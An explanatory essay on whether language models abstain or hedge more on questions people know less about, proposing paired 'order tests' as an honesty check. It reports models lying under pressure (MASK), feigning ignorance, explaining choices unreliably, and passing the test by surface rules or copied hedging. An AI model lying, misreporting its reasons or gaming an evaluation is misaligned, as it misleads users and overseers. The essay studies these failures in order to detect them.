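# Do language models abstain more where people know less?

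## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write replies to questions. Most replies are answers, but some are statements such as "I don't know" or answers with a warning that they may be wrong. Researchers study these expressions of doubt because models also write false statements in a fluent, confident tone, and readers who cannot check an answer have little else to help them judge whether it is true.

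People also say they don't know, and what they don't know follows a pattern. Someone who follows the news can name the winner of last year's election but can only guess who will win next year's. They can report what they are feeling but must guess what a stranger is feeling, and they can see the weather outside their window but not in a distant village. Each example gives a matched pair, which is two questions with similar wording and topic that differ in one feature, such as whether they concern the past or the future. An epistemic asymmetry is the regular difference in how much a person can know about the two sides of such a pair. The question is whether a language model also refuses or expresses doubt more often on the side people know less about. If it does, the pattern might serve as a check on honesty when nobody has the right answers.

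### Three asymmetries

In *The Empirical Content of the Epistemic Asymmetry*, Kutach (2014) uses an imagined experiment to describe how knowledge of the past differs from knowledge of the future. A vast number of people read the same description of an event and are rewarded for saying correctly whether it occurs. Some must answer before the event and others after it. Kutach predicts that people will do much better with the later deadline for many kinds of event, and much better with the earlier one for few kinds. The claim covers only events that anyone could observe. A lottery draw fits it, because the result is hard to predict and easy to look up. The moon's existence tomorrow is an exception, because anyone can answer correctly today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* takes it as a fact that people know more about the past, and discusses whether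 thermodynamics explains it.

Whether people know their own minds better than others do is more contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026), most philosophers think that knowledge of one's own mental states is especially secure and comes from a method nobody else can use. A minority disagree, including Gilbert Ryle, who suggested in 1949 that the difference is at most one of degree and arises because we are always present to observe our own behaviour. Psychologists have also found people unreliable about the causes of their own choices. A question about a present feeling is a better test than one about a motive, since many philosophers hold that a sensation such as pain is just as it seems to the person who has it.

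*The Long and Winding Road to Uncertainty* (Glaser, Lewandowski and Düsing, 2015) starts from the premise that less information exists about events the farther away they are in time or space. It uses construal level theory, a psychological theory that measures distance in time, in space and between people from the self here and now. The three pairs are then three directions away from that point. The paper also distinguishes the information people have from the information they feel they have, and distance may make people feel less certain even when the facts are equally available. Technology weakens the asymmetry between near and far more than the others, because a phone can show the weather in a distant village within seconds, but no device can show next year's election result.

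### Declining, hedging and giving a number

Wen, Yao and colleagues' survey *Know Your Limits* (2025) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. It places abstention on a scale from 0 (the model answers) to 1 (it refuses outright), with mixed replies in between, such as one that declares the question unanswerable and then supposes an answer. A narrower definition is more practical for comparing kinds of question. Under that definition, abstention means declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and hedging means giving an answer while signalling doubt about it. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, label the two separately, but one of their scores adds them together. If a model hedged on questions about the future and abstained on questions about strangers, that score would show no difference between the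 two kinds of question.

Models also refuse for reasons other than ignorance. Wen and colleagues count refusals that protect safety or privacy as abstention, and say a system should also abstain when a user asks for its personal opinions. These refusals complicate the comparison between self and others, because privacy rules add refusals about strangers and rules against opinions add refusals about the model itself.

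Hedges are harder to count than refusals. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, trace the idea of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges can make a statement more or less fuzzy. Later linguists described hedges as a way to show how committed a speaker is to the truth of a claim. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give a range, rather than a single number, for how sure a model seemed when it used a given expression. The English ranges were about 23 percentage points wide on average. Japanese speakers gave expressions of high confidence lower values than speakers of the other six languages did.

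A hedging word does not guarantee doubt, either. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of how models interpret ambiguous social situations, found that 63 of 72 replies used words such as "maybe" but still favoured a single reading. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examined small models that had no training on human feedback, and found that how often they expressed doubt depended on the style of their training text. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where writers rarely hedge, almost never expressed doubt, whether or not the question fell within what they had learned. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that if a model hedges everything equally, its hedges give the reader no information. They want hedges to match the model's own uncertainty about each answer, as measured by how likely it is to contradict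 itself when asked again.

Stated confidence is the probability or percentage a model gives in words for its own answer being correct. It is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that 80% of the answers a model marks as 80% sure are correct. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were worse calibrated than hedges. Agreement between repeated answers was better calibrated than either, and the probabilities the model computes internally for each option were the best calibrated.

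A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which questions to decline. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Abstention depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

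### Answering fewer questions

Selective prediction means answering only some questions so that more of the answers given are right. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system as two functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to release it, usually by comparing an uncertainty score with a threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measure the result with two quantities. For N questions with C right answers and E wrong ones,

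coverage = (C + E) / N

error rate among answers = E / (C + E)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it instead declines the 30 it is least sure of, it gets 63 of the remaining 70 right.

| | Answers all 100 | Declines 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 63 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 7 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Error rate among answers | 30% | 10% |

The model gave up 7 right answers to avoid 23 mistakes. Had it picked the 30 questions at random, it would have dropped about 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which would have lowered its coverage but left its error rate at 30%. The fall to 10% therefore comes entirely from discrimination rather than from caution.

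Whether the trade is worth making depends on how bad a mistake is. Terven and colleagues set a number τ between 0 and 1 and score a right answer as 1 − τ, a wrong one as −τ and an abstention as 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − τ, so it should answer only when p is greater than τ. In the example, 7 of the 30 declined answers would have been right, or 23%, so declining them as a group raises the average score whenever τ is above 0.23. At τ = 0.5, declining them raises the average score per question from 0.20 to 0.28. At τ = 0.2, it lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.49. On a test that only counts right answers, the model that answers everything scores higher, 70 to 63, and Şenol and colleagues observe that this kind of scoring rewards confident guessing.

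The trade-off is worse for real models than in the example. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions, with discrimination within the range reported in published studies. The model had to discard 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. With discrimination at the top of the published range, it still had to discard about 28%.

### Honesty and accuracy

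A model can be wrong without being dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, call a model accurate when its belief matches the truth and honest when its statement matches its belief. Belief here means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. The researchers ask for that answer in neutral terms, then raise the same point in a setting where a falsehood would be convenient, and record a lie if the two replies conflict. Across 27 models, the newest from early 2025, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are old now, but the result shows why a score for correct answers cannot replace a score for honesty.

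An honest model says what it believes and expresses any doubt it has. Suppose a model's training text names the wrong architect for a bridge, and the model repeats the name without reservation. Its statement is false but honest, one of the errors that Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes". A model that guesses the right architect and presents the guess as certain is accurate but not fully honest. Nor is a model that knows the name and replies "I don't know", even though it has said nothing false about the bridge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues record evasive replies separately from lies, so their honesty score does not penalise a model for falsely claiming ignorance.

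### Unknown to everyone, or only to the model

An unknowable question is one that nobody can answer reliably when it is asked, such as who will win next year's election. Other questions have a definite answer that a particular model lacks, such as who won an election held after its training cutoff, the date after which events are absent from its training data. Şenol and colleagues make this distinction between their own test questions and those of an earlier benchmark, SelfAware, which are "unanswerable to anyone". The same wording can fall into either category depending on when the question is asked. "Who won the election?" is unknowable on the eve of the vote, but a few days later anyone who has heard the result can answer it.

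The three pairs differ in who knows the answer. Nobody knows the result of the future election, though polls may narrow the guess. The stranger knows their own feelings, and the villagers know their weather. A model may abstain on the election because it detects that nobody can answer the question yet, but to abstain on the village it has to detect that it lacks information other people have.

Models seem to be worse at recognizing their own gaps than at recognizing faulty questions. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 18 models to say, whenever they declined to answer, whether the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or whether it was sound but beyond their abilities. This is close to the distinction between unknowable and merely unknown, though an ambiguous question is not quite an unknowable one. On questions that require factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash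 scored 72 out of 100 at identifying faulty questions and 29 at identifying its own gaps, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored about 70 and 4.

### Why a model's knowledge may follow another order

People know less about things farther from where they are, because their knowledge starts with what they see, feel and remember. A language model starts from text, so its knowledge is more limited on subjects that less text covers.

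A model's knowledge of events stops at its training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense. Across 13 models trained only on raw text, the year at which the past tense gave way to the present or future was, on average, within 10 months of the cutoff. Telling instruction-tuned models what year it was changed the year they stated in 95% of attempts, but changed the year their verbs implied in only 2%. A model can therefore treat an event that happened between its cutoff and today as if it were still in the future. Knowledge from before the cutoff is uneven too. On French trivia, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models did best on historical and timeless questions and worse on recent ones, perhaps because encyclopedias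 and schoolbooks often repeat the older facts.

A model may have no special advantage in predicting its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and compared the predictions with what they did. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour better than that model's own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). If that holds widely, a model that is more confident about itself than about others shares this pattern with people, but not their reason for it, which is that they know more about themselves.

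Nearness is an even weaker guide to what information a model has. A model working from its training alone cannot observe the current weather anywhere, whether outside the user's home or in a distant village. For lasting facts, its training probably covers a famous city on another continent better than a small town near the user, because more people have written about the city. Search tools and sensors change what a model can find out, so they also change the order one should expect.

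No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured all three asymmetries on the same models. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), for example, covers only time, separating future tense from unknowability. The evidence on other minds and distant places comes from other teams, who tested different models and counted refusals differently, so a larger gap in one study than in another may reflect the method as much as the kind of question.

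## What people know less about, and where they admit it

To compare a model with people, we need to know how much people know about each side of a matched pair and how readily they admit not knowing. Most of the evidence on both questions is about the past and the future.

### Testing knowledge with a deadline

Kutach models the deadline test on a school exam. An examiner asks a yes-or-no question, checks the answer independently, and credits a person with knowledge if their answer agrees with the check. For example, the question might be whether more than five thousand dolphins are alive in January 2040. One person might have to answer ten years before 2040 begins, and another five months after it begins. Each may answer only once.

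A single right answer could be luck, so the test needs very large numbers of people. Some people might also fail only because they ran out of time to calculate. Someone might predict tomorrow's weather correctly, for example, if they had two weeks to work it out. Kutach would therefore cut off new information at the deadline but allow extra time for thinking. Intentions are harder to deal with, because someone who has to predict whether anyone nearby will clap in the next five seconds can say yes and then clap. The philosopher Michael Dummett distinguished this kind of knowledge from prediction based on causal laws, and Kutach suggests restraining people after they answer to separate the two.

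Kutach's prediction concerns "many" kinds of event, but there is no sensible way to count them, and no sharp line divides those that show the asymmetry from those that don't. The size of the gap in any real test, of people or models, will therefore always depend on which events the researchers choose.

Kutach notes that a computer can take the same kind of test, for example on the local price of bananas. He also expects that no special group of people and no technology will reliably predict events that are much easier to know afterwards than beforehand. If he is right, better training may help a model predict elections, where there is something to learn from, but it will not help with lottery draws.

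A second imaginary experiment makes this limit more precise. People bet on a future event against a machine that knows the complete physical state of the world at the deadline, knows the laws of nature, and calculates a probability p that the event will occur. Someone who says yes wins 999(1 − p) dollars if it occurs and loses 1001p dollars if it doesn't. If p is the true chance, the average result is

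p × 999(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 1001p = −2p(1 − p)

The same holds for someone who says no. At p = 0.5 the average loss is 50 cents a bet, and only a person who knew something beyond the present state and the laws could win in the long run. Kutach expects nobody to do so. Real machines are much easier to beat. For example, people know that a certain brood of cicadas reappears every 17 years, which a computer could hardly work out by simulating every particle in the solar system.

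Neither experiment measures whether people admit ignorance. The deadline test doesn't penalize wrong answers or reward silence, so someone with no idea should guess. The bet against the machine penalizes silence as much as a wrong answer. Kutach's argument therefore supports a prediction about what people know, but doesn't settle what they would say if they could decline to answer.

### Where the advantage of the past comes from

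The past can be as hard to work out as the future. Suppose the weather in some place changes randomly from day to day, with probabilities that stay the same. The pair "yesterday and today" then follows the same statistics as the pair "today and tomorrow", so today's weather gives as much information about yesterday's as about tomorrow's. A newcomer with no memories or records of the place would guess both equally well.

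In Smith and Vul's *Looking forwards and backwards* (2014), fifty students watched a ball move across a simulated table for three quarters of a second. In one block of trials they marked where it would cross a line if it kept going, and in the other they marked where it had crossed the line before they saw it. Each of the 150 trials in one block had a time-reversed copy in the other, with the same correct answer. The students' average answers correlated with the correct answers at 0.87 for the future and 0.85 for the past, and the two sets of averages correlated with each other at 0.96. Individual answers varied more for the past, so the past was, if anything, harder to judge.

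Real life differs because people remember the past and talk about it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal asymmetries in inferring unobserved past and future events*, tested whether this helps even someone who has no memories of the events. They showed 36 people segments of the television drama *Why Women Kill*, each about two minutes long, and asked them to write what had happened just before or what would happen just after. Another 37 people did the same with *The Chair*. The researchers then checked each guess against the events of the story, including those off screen. The table gives the number of guesses about the past per guess about the future when viewers had no hint about which characters would appear.

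| Guesses about the past per guess about the future | *Why Women Kill* | *The Chair* |
|---|---|---|
| All guesses | 1.05 (no clear difference) | 0.93 (no clear difference) |
| Guesses that matched an event in the story | 1.61 | 4.00 |
| Guesses that matched nothing | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matches in the adjacent segment | 0.92 (no clear difference) | 0.44 (no clear difference) |
| Matches further away | 9.10 | 7.98 |

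Viewers did no better on the segment just before what they had watched than on the one just after. They did better on the past only for events further back, which they identified eight or nine times as often as events equally far ahead. They offered about as many guesses about the future as about the past, but more of their guesses about the future were wrong. This is weak evidence about admitting ignorance because the instructions asked for guesses, although viewers could have written less about the future.

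Much of the advantage came from the dialogue. Characters referred to past events 52 times and future ones 30 times in *Why Women Kill*, and 46 and 7 times in *The Chair*. In *Why Women Kill*, a reference raised the odds that viewers would guess an event about thirteenfold for past events and eightfold for future ones. Viewers also guessed unmentioned past events better than unmentioned future ones, but no clear difference remained once the researchers also excluded events next to a mentioned one. This last result is less secure for *The Chair*, because the researchers had to relabel events to follow its interleaved storylines, a correction they had not planned.

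To find out whether ordinary talk has the same tilt, Xu and colleagues used software to find references to past and future events in 12 collections of dialogue from television, films, novels and real conversations. Of the roughly 24 million references it found, 56% were to the past. Past references outnumbered future ones in 11 of the 12 collections. The exception was a set of conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to make a donation, a subject that naturally concerns the future. The ratio of past to future references averaged 1.44 across the collections, but the pooled ratio was 1.27 because the largest collections dominate the pooled count.

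Several earlier studies cited by Xu and colleagues found that people's spontaneous thoughts concern the future more than the past, while their conversations and social media messages concern the past more. Language models learn from what people write and say, so their training text is probably also more about the past.

### More knowledge without more caution

The drama study counted correct guesses, but past and future can also be compared by asking people for probabilities. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment, published by Carlson in 1993, in which the same people answered questions such as how likely it was that IBM stock would rise next week, or had risen last week. They scored better on the past. Carlson used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1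 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 70%, for example, scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A better Brier score can have more than one cause. The score breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − D

O depends only on how often the events occur, C is the calibration error, and D measures discrimination. Suppose half of a set of stocks rose. Someone who remembers nothing and answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which stocks rose, and scores 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25. If they remembered every result, they would score 0.25 + 0 − 0.25 = 0. Knowledge of the past therefore mainly increases D.

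Knowing more about something doesn't always make people less overconfident about it. Fleming and colleagues asked people which of two circles contained more dots, and set the difficulty so that each person would be right about 71% of the time. After each of 200 choices, people stated how sure they were that they had been right. Before every fifth choice, they also stated how likely they were to get it right. The payment scheme rewarded honest probabilities. When judging a past choice, people could use information about that choice, such as how quickly they had made it. Their predictions followed their confidence over a longer run of trials. Yet overconfidence was much the same for past and future choices, and people who were more confident about one also tended to be more confident about the other.

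### Betting on a die that has already landed

*Uncertainty Revisited* (Guttel and Harel, 2008, *Michigan Law Review*) reviews experiments in which people are more willing to bet on a future die toss than on a past one whose result they don't know, even though the odds and payoffs are the same. People in these experiments are also more confident in their guesses about the future.

In one of the earliest experiments of this kind, Rothbart and Snyder (1970) asked people to roll a die and bet on the result. Some bet before the roll, and others bet after it but before seeing the die. Those who bet before the roll were more confident and staked more money, although everyone had a one-in-six chance. Rothbart and Snyder suspected magical thinking, since people may feel they can influence a die they haven't thrown yet.

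That explanation does not fit every case. In Brun and Teigen (1990), *Prediction and postdiction preferences in guessing*, most people preferred to guess beforehand even when someone else threw the die or when the question was the sex of a child. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, offered 184 people a choice between two bets on a stock picked at random from a newspaper. They could guess whether its price would rise or fall tomorrow, or whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without checking the paper. Either bet paid $5 for a correct guess, and 67% chose tomorrow. People in Carlson's experiment judged past stock movements better than future ones, so people can prefer to bet on the kind of question they know less about.

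People usually know more about the past than the future, and they will bet on what they remember, such as who won last year's election. In the die and random stock experiments, the experimenters removed this advantage by using past facts that people didn't know but could have known. Heath and Tversky propose that people judge their competence in such cases by comparing what they know with what anyone could know. A person who has to guess yesterday's stock price feels ignorant because it is in the newspaper, whereas not knowing tomorrow's price is no failing because nobody can look it up.

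Credit and blame play a part too. Heath and Tversky argue that experts can take credit for a correct guess and blame a wrong one on chance, whereas when people know little about a subject, a correct guess looks like luck and a wrong one like ignorance. In Brun and Teigen, most people agreed that a wrong guess about the past was more uncomfortable than one about the future. If that is why people hold back, their reluctance partly reflects how they would feel or look if they were wrong.

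Another of Heath and Tversky's experiments shows that willingness to bet can also differ from stated confidence. People answered 30 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history or sport and said how sure they were of each answer. They then chose between betting on that answer and entering a lottery with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. Someone who trusted their own number should have been indifferent. Instead, people tended to choose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65%, and their own answer when it was higher. The students who played for money were overconfident, with an average confidence of 60% but only 47% of their answers correct.

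### When the game is real

The preference for guessing beforehand may depend on imagining the game. In *Guessing Chance Events*, Rowley, McColgan and colleagues asked 71 undergraduates and 28 older adults to read about a die game and imagine playing it. Both groups preferred to guess before the throw, as in the earlier studies. But when children aged about five to eight, two groups of teenagers and 17 adult college students played or watched a real game, they preferred to guess after the die had landed out of sight. None of these live-game groups behaved as Heath and Tversky's explanation predicts.

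These results are compatible with Rothbart and Snyder's, whose participants also rolled a real die, because the two studies measured different things. Rothbart and Snyder compared how confident people were and how much they staked, while Rowley and colleagues asked which version of the game people wanted to play. Someone might prefer a version because it is more fun, and most people in Brun and Teigen's studies did find predictions more exciting. The sample of adults in the live game was also small. The safest reading is that people treat an unknown past differently from an unknowable future, but the direction of the difference depends on how an experimenter asks.

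Unlike the adults in the betting studies, young children were less cautious about the hidden past than about the future. Rowley and colleagues cite earlier work in which children aged four to six were more likely to accept that a chance event could have several outcomes before it happened than after it had happened out of their sight. Once the outcome was fixed, they were more inclined to settle on one, although they knew no more about it.

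### Other minds and distant places

For the other two pairs, the difference in knowledge is less regular, and there is less evidence on what people admit. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) compared people's ratings of their own personality with ratings by friends and strangers, and checked them against behaviour in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, which are hard for others to see. Their friends were better judges of traits related to intellect, on which people have a reason to flatter themselves. All three groups were about equally good at judging traits related to extraversion, which anyone can observe. A question about how clever someone is would therefore be a poor test of the self–other pair, because that person may be a worse judge than their friends.

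People have a clearer advantage in knowing their own plans and memories. In Kutach's clapping example, the person who intends to clap knows something a bystander can only guess. A stranger also knows their own past much better than anyone watching does, and conversation passes some of that knowledge on. Xu and colleagues suggest that a listener who can ask questions would learn more about the past than one who only overhears, even in a conversation about future plans, because the speaker has more to tell about the past.

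Heath and Tversky's explanation predicts that people should feel more ignorant about a stranger's feelings or a village's weather, which the stranger and the villagers know, than about a lottery that nobody has drawn yet, even if their guesses are equally good. The experiments on dice and stocks do not test this because they varied only time. A better test would be a survey that asked the same question about the respondent and another household member, or about the respondent's own town and a distant one, and counted the "don't know" answers. Those answers would also be closer to a model's abstentions than bets are, because a person who prefers one bet to another has not declined to answer a question.

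### Which human pattern to use

A check on honesty that uses abstention should compare the model with the pattern in what people know, adjusted for what the model could have learned. The pattern in what people admit is a poor standard because it changes with the wording of the task, whether the game is real, and how embarrassing a mistake would be. A model can also reproduce that pattern by copying the hedging in its training text, even if its hedging doesn't track what it has learned. A model that hedged more about yesterday's stock price than about tomorrow's would resemble the people in Heath and Tversky's experiment, but that would not show that it had less information about yesterday's price.

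The betting experiments can still supply a control. Someone guessing a die roll has a one-in-six chance of being right, whether the die has already landed out of sight or hasn't been thrown yet. A model that tracks only its chance of being right should be equally unsure in both cases. If it abstains more in one case, something other than that chance is affecting its answers, perhaps the tense of the question or a habit learned from people.

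## What an order test can show when the answers are missing

In an order test, a researcher collects matched pairs of questions in which the answer to one, a, should be easier to know than the answer to the other, b, and checks whether the model abstains more often on b. The researcher has to rank the two questions in each pair but doesn't need the answer to either. For example, nobody can grade a forecast of next year's election yet, but anyone can tell that its result is harder to know than the result of last year's.

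### A test on 100 pairs

Let A(q) be 1 if the model abstains on question q and 0 if it answers. Over n pairs, the test measures

gap = (total of A(b) − total of A(a)) / n

The model passes if the gap is above zero by more than chance would explain. The same test works with stated confidence instead of abstention. Researchers tested models' confidence about future facts as early as 2021.

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 pairs of questions, such as who won a country's last election and who will win its next one, and gets these results:

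| | Abstains on the future question | Answers the future question |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on the past question | 14 | 6 |
| Answers the past question | 30 | 50 |

The model abstains on 44 future questions and 20 past ones, so the gap is 24 percentage points. The 64 pairs in which it treats both questions alike don't affect the gap. In the other 36, it abstains only on the future question 30 times and only on the past question 6 times, and (30 − 6) / 100 gives the same 24 points.

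McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether luck could explain the split. If the model had no tendency either way, each of the 36 pairs would be like a coin toss. A fair coin lands heads at least 30 times in 36 tosses about once in 29,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 13 to 35 points. If the split had been 21 to 15, the gap would have been 6 points, and a fair coin would land heads at least 21 times in one attempt out of five.

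This calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If all 100 came from one template with only the country changed, a quirk in how the model handles that template could produce most of the gap. A researcher should therefore vary the topics and the wording.

### When a model becomes more cautious

Some models decline far more questions than others, so an order test should separate general caution from knowledge. Suppose a model abstains when its doubt about a question passes a threshold. Making the model more cautious lowers the threshold for every question, so it abstains more on both questions in each pair. It will still abstain more on questions about the future, as long as its doubt about them tends to be greater.

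The table shows how the gap in the example changes when the odds of abstaining (the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of answering) are multiplied by the same factor for past and future questions.

| Odds of abstaining | Past questions | Future questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 100 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Divided by 10 | 2.4% | 7.3% | 4.8 |
| As in the example | 20% | 44% | 24 |
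| Multiplied by 10 | 71% | 89% | 17 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 96.2% | 98.7% | 2.6 |

The gap in abstention rates between past and future questions never changes direction, but it almost disappears when the rates are near 0% or 100%. With 100 pairs, a gap of half a point is less than one question, so the researcher would probably see no difference. A model that answers everything or declines everything has a gap of zero. The test can therefore compare the direction of the gap across models but not its size, because a model with a gap of 5 points may separate past from future as well as one with a gap of 24.

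Caution that applies to only one side can change the gap even when the model's knowledge stays the same. If a developer trains a model to refuse election forecasts, perhaps to avoid seeming partisan, the gap will grow.

### Different reasons for passing

An honest model can pass the order test because it has less information about the future and says so. To pass for the right reason, it has to recognise its ignorance as well as admit it. A model that sincerely but wrongly believed it could predict elections would answer confidently and fail the test without lying.

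A model that declines any question containing the word "will" could do even better without any information about what people can know. If the word appears in every future question and no past one, the model abstains on all 100 future questions and answers all the past ones, for a gap of 100 points. Questions such as "Will the sun rise tomorrow?" would reveal the rule, as would future questions that avoid the word. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* varies tense and knowability separately for this reason.

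A model that copies human hedging can also pass the test, because people often write that it is too early to call the next election and rarely write that about the last one. This model is harder to detect than one that follows the "will" rule because it would probably answer the question about the sunrise correctly. Questions about obscure facts are a better way to detect it. An encyclopedia states the name of a small town's mayor in 1950 as flatly as the name of a president. A model that copies this tone would answer questions about either name with the same confidence, even if it had learned only the president's.

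Asking a model why it abstained may not produce a reliable answer. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy and safety, and name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a simple statistical model to each language model's earlier choices. It predicted new choices 80% of the time, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the language model's answer only 61% of the time. The statistical model may be wrong about what drove a choice, but a language model can behave in an orderly way and still explain its choices unreliably.

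### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is honest or an imitator that copies human hedging. An honest model passes the order test 95% of the time and fails occasionally because of bad luck or badly chosen pairs. An imitator passes 80% of the time. Bayes' rule says how a result should change the researcher's opinion:

new odds of honesty = old odds × (chance of the result if honest / chance of the result if an imitator)

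A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. A researcher who starts at 50% should move to 54% after a pass and to 20% after a failure. A failure is much more informative, but a researcher starting at 50% should expect only one test in eight to fail.

Better questions help more than repeating the test. It would take 14 independent passes to raise the odds that the model is honest from even to above 10 to 1. The passes are unlikely to be independent, because an imitator that passes on elections will probably pass on football for the same reason. If controls such as the obscure mayor cut the imitator's pass rate to 20% and left the honest model's at 95%, a single pass would multiply those odds by 4.75, raising the probability from 50% to 83%.

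These rates are invented. Researchers could estimate real rates by training some models to imitate human hedging and others to abstain when they lack information, then giving both groups the same test.

### Pairs that run the wrong way

Some future events are easier to know about than some past ones. Astronomers can predict to within seconds when the total solar eclipse of 2 August 2027 will cross Egypt. But nobody can find out what a particular baker in Cairo ate on 2 August 1727 if no one recorded it. An honest, well-informed model should answer a question about the eclipse's timing and abstain on one about the baker's food.

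The six pairs in the example where the model abstained only on the past question may be cases like this, in which case the model was right and the researcher's ranking was wrong. Suppose an honest model abstains only on the harder question in 36 of 100 pairs and treats the rest alike. If the researcher has ranked a share r of those 36 pairs the wrong way round, the measured gap is

gap = 36 × (1 − 2r) points

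The gap is 36 points if every pair is ranked correctly, 24 if one in six is reversed, and zero if half are reversed. A small gap may therefore reflect poor rankings. Also, a model that agrees with the researcher on every pair may be responding only to tense.

Each pair of questions therefore needs its own ranking. A researcher could ask several people which of the two they would find easier to answer if they had a day to look it up, and drop any pairs they disagree on. The researcher must also allow for what the model could have learned, for example by dropping pairs about elections held after its training cutoff.

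### Checks that rest on logic

Some rules have no exceptions. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall, so a forecast of the total for 2032 should not be lower than one for 2028. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn such rules into tests that need no answers. In their notation, f(x) is the model's answer to question x, and a rule has the form

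P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

An order test uses questions whose relation to each other constrains their answers. In the Everest case, both questions ask for the total, but the second asks about a later year, so its answer must be at least as high as the first answer. If the answers violate this constraint, at least one is wrong, but the test can't show which.

In 16% of cases, GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, strongly violated rules of this kind, in which a quantity can only rise or only fall. When it had to keep four related probabilities consistent with Bayes' rule, it strongly violated the rule in 59% of cases. Today's models are much stronger, but better performance does not guarantee consistency. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 positions in ways that could not affect who should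 win. Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them.

Fluri and colleagues' test of bail decisions is the closest to an order test. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A worse record should never help a suspect, so a single reversal shows a mistake even if nobody knows who deserves bail. In an order test, a single reversal may instead be a legitimate exception, like the eclipse. Fluri and colleagues suggest that testers could use looser rules to find more problems if people then review each apparent violation, and an order test would need such a review.

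Consistency is useful for judging accuracy only if the two are correlated. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), using 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score once the outcomes were known.

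One of their measures treats the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting them. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. In a market with a $1 subsidy, it is about 1 cent when p and q are 50% and 60%, and about 6 cents when they are 89% and 1%. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but ten points is a larger error near 0% or 100%. Similarly, when the model rarely abstains, a gap of a few points in abstention can represent a large difference in doubt.

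The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with poor forecasts. Each range covers two ways of measuring inconsistency, and a positive number means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Rule | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities fit together | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| An event is at least as likely as anything that guarantees it | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
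| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |

The rule most like an order test is that an event must be at least as probable as anything that guarantees it, because this rule only constrains which probability is higher. Consistency with it correlated moderately with accuracy on the market questions and weakly on the news questions. Part of every correlation may reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

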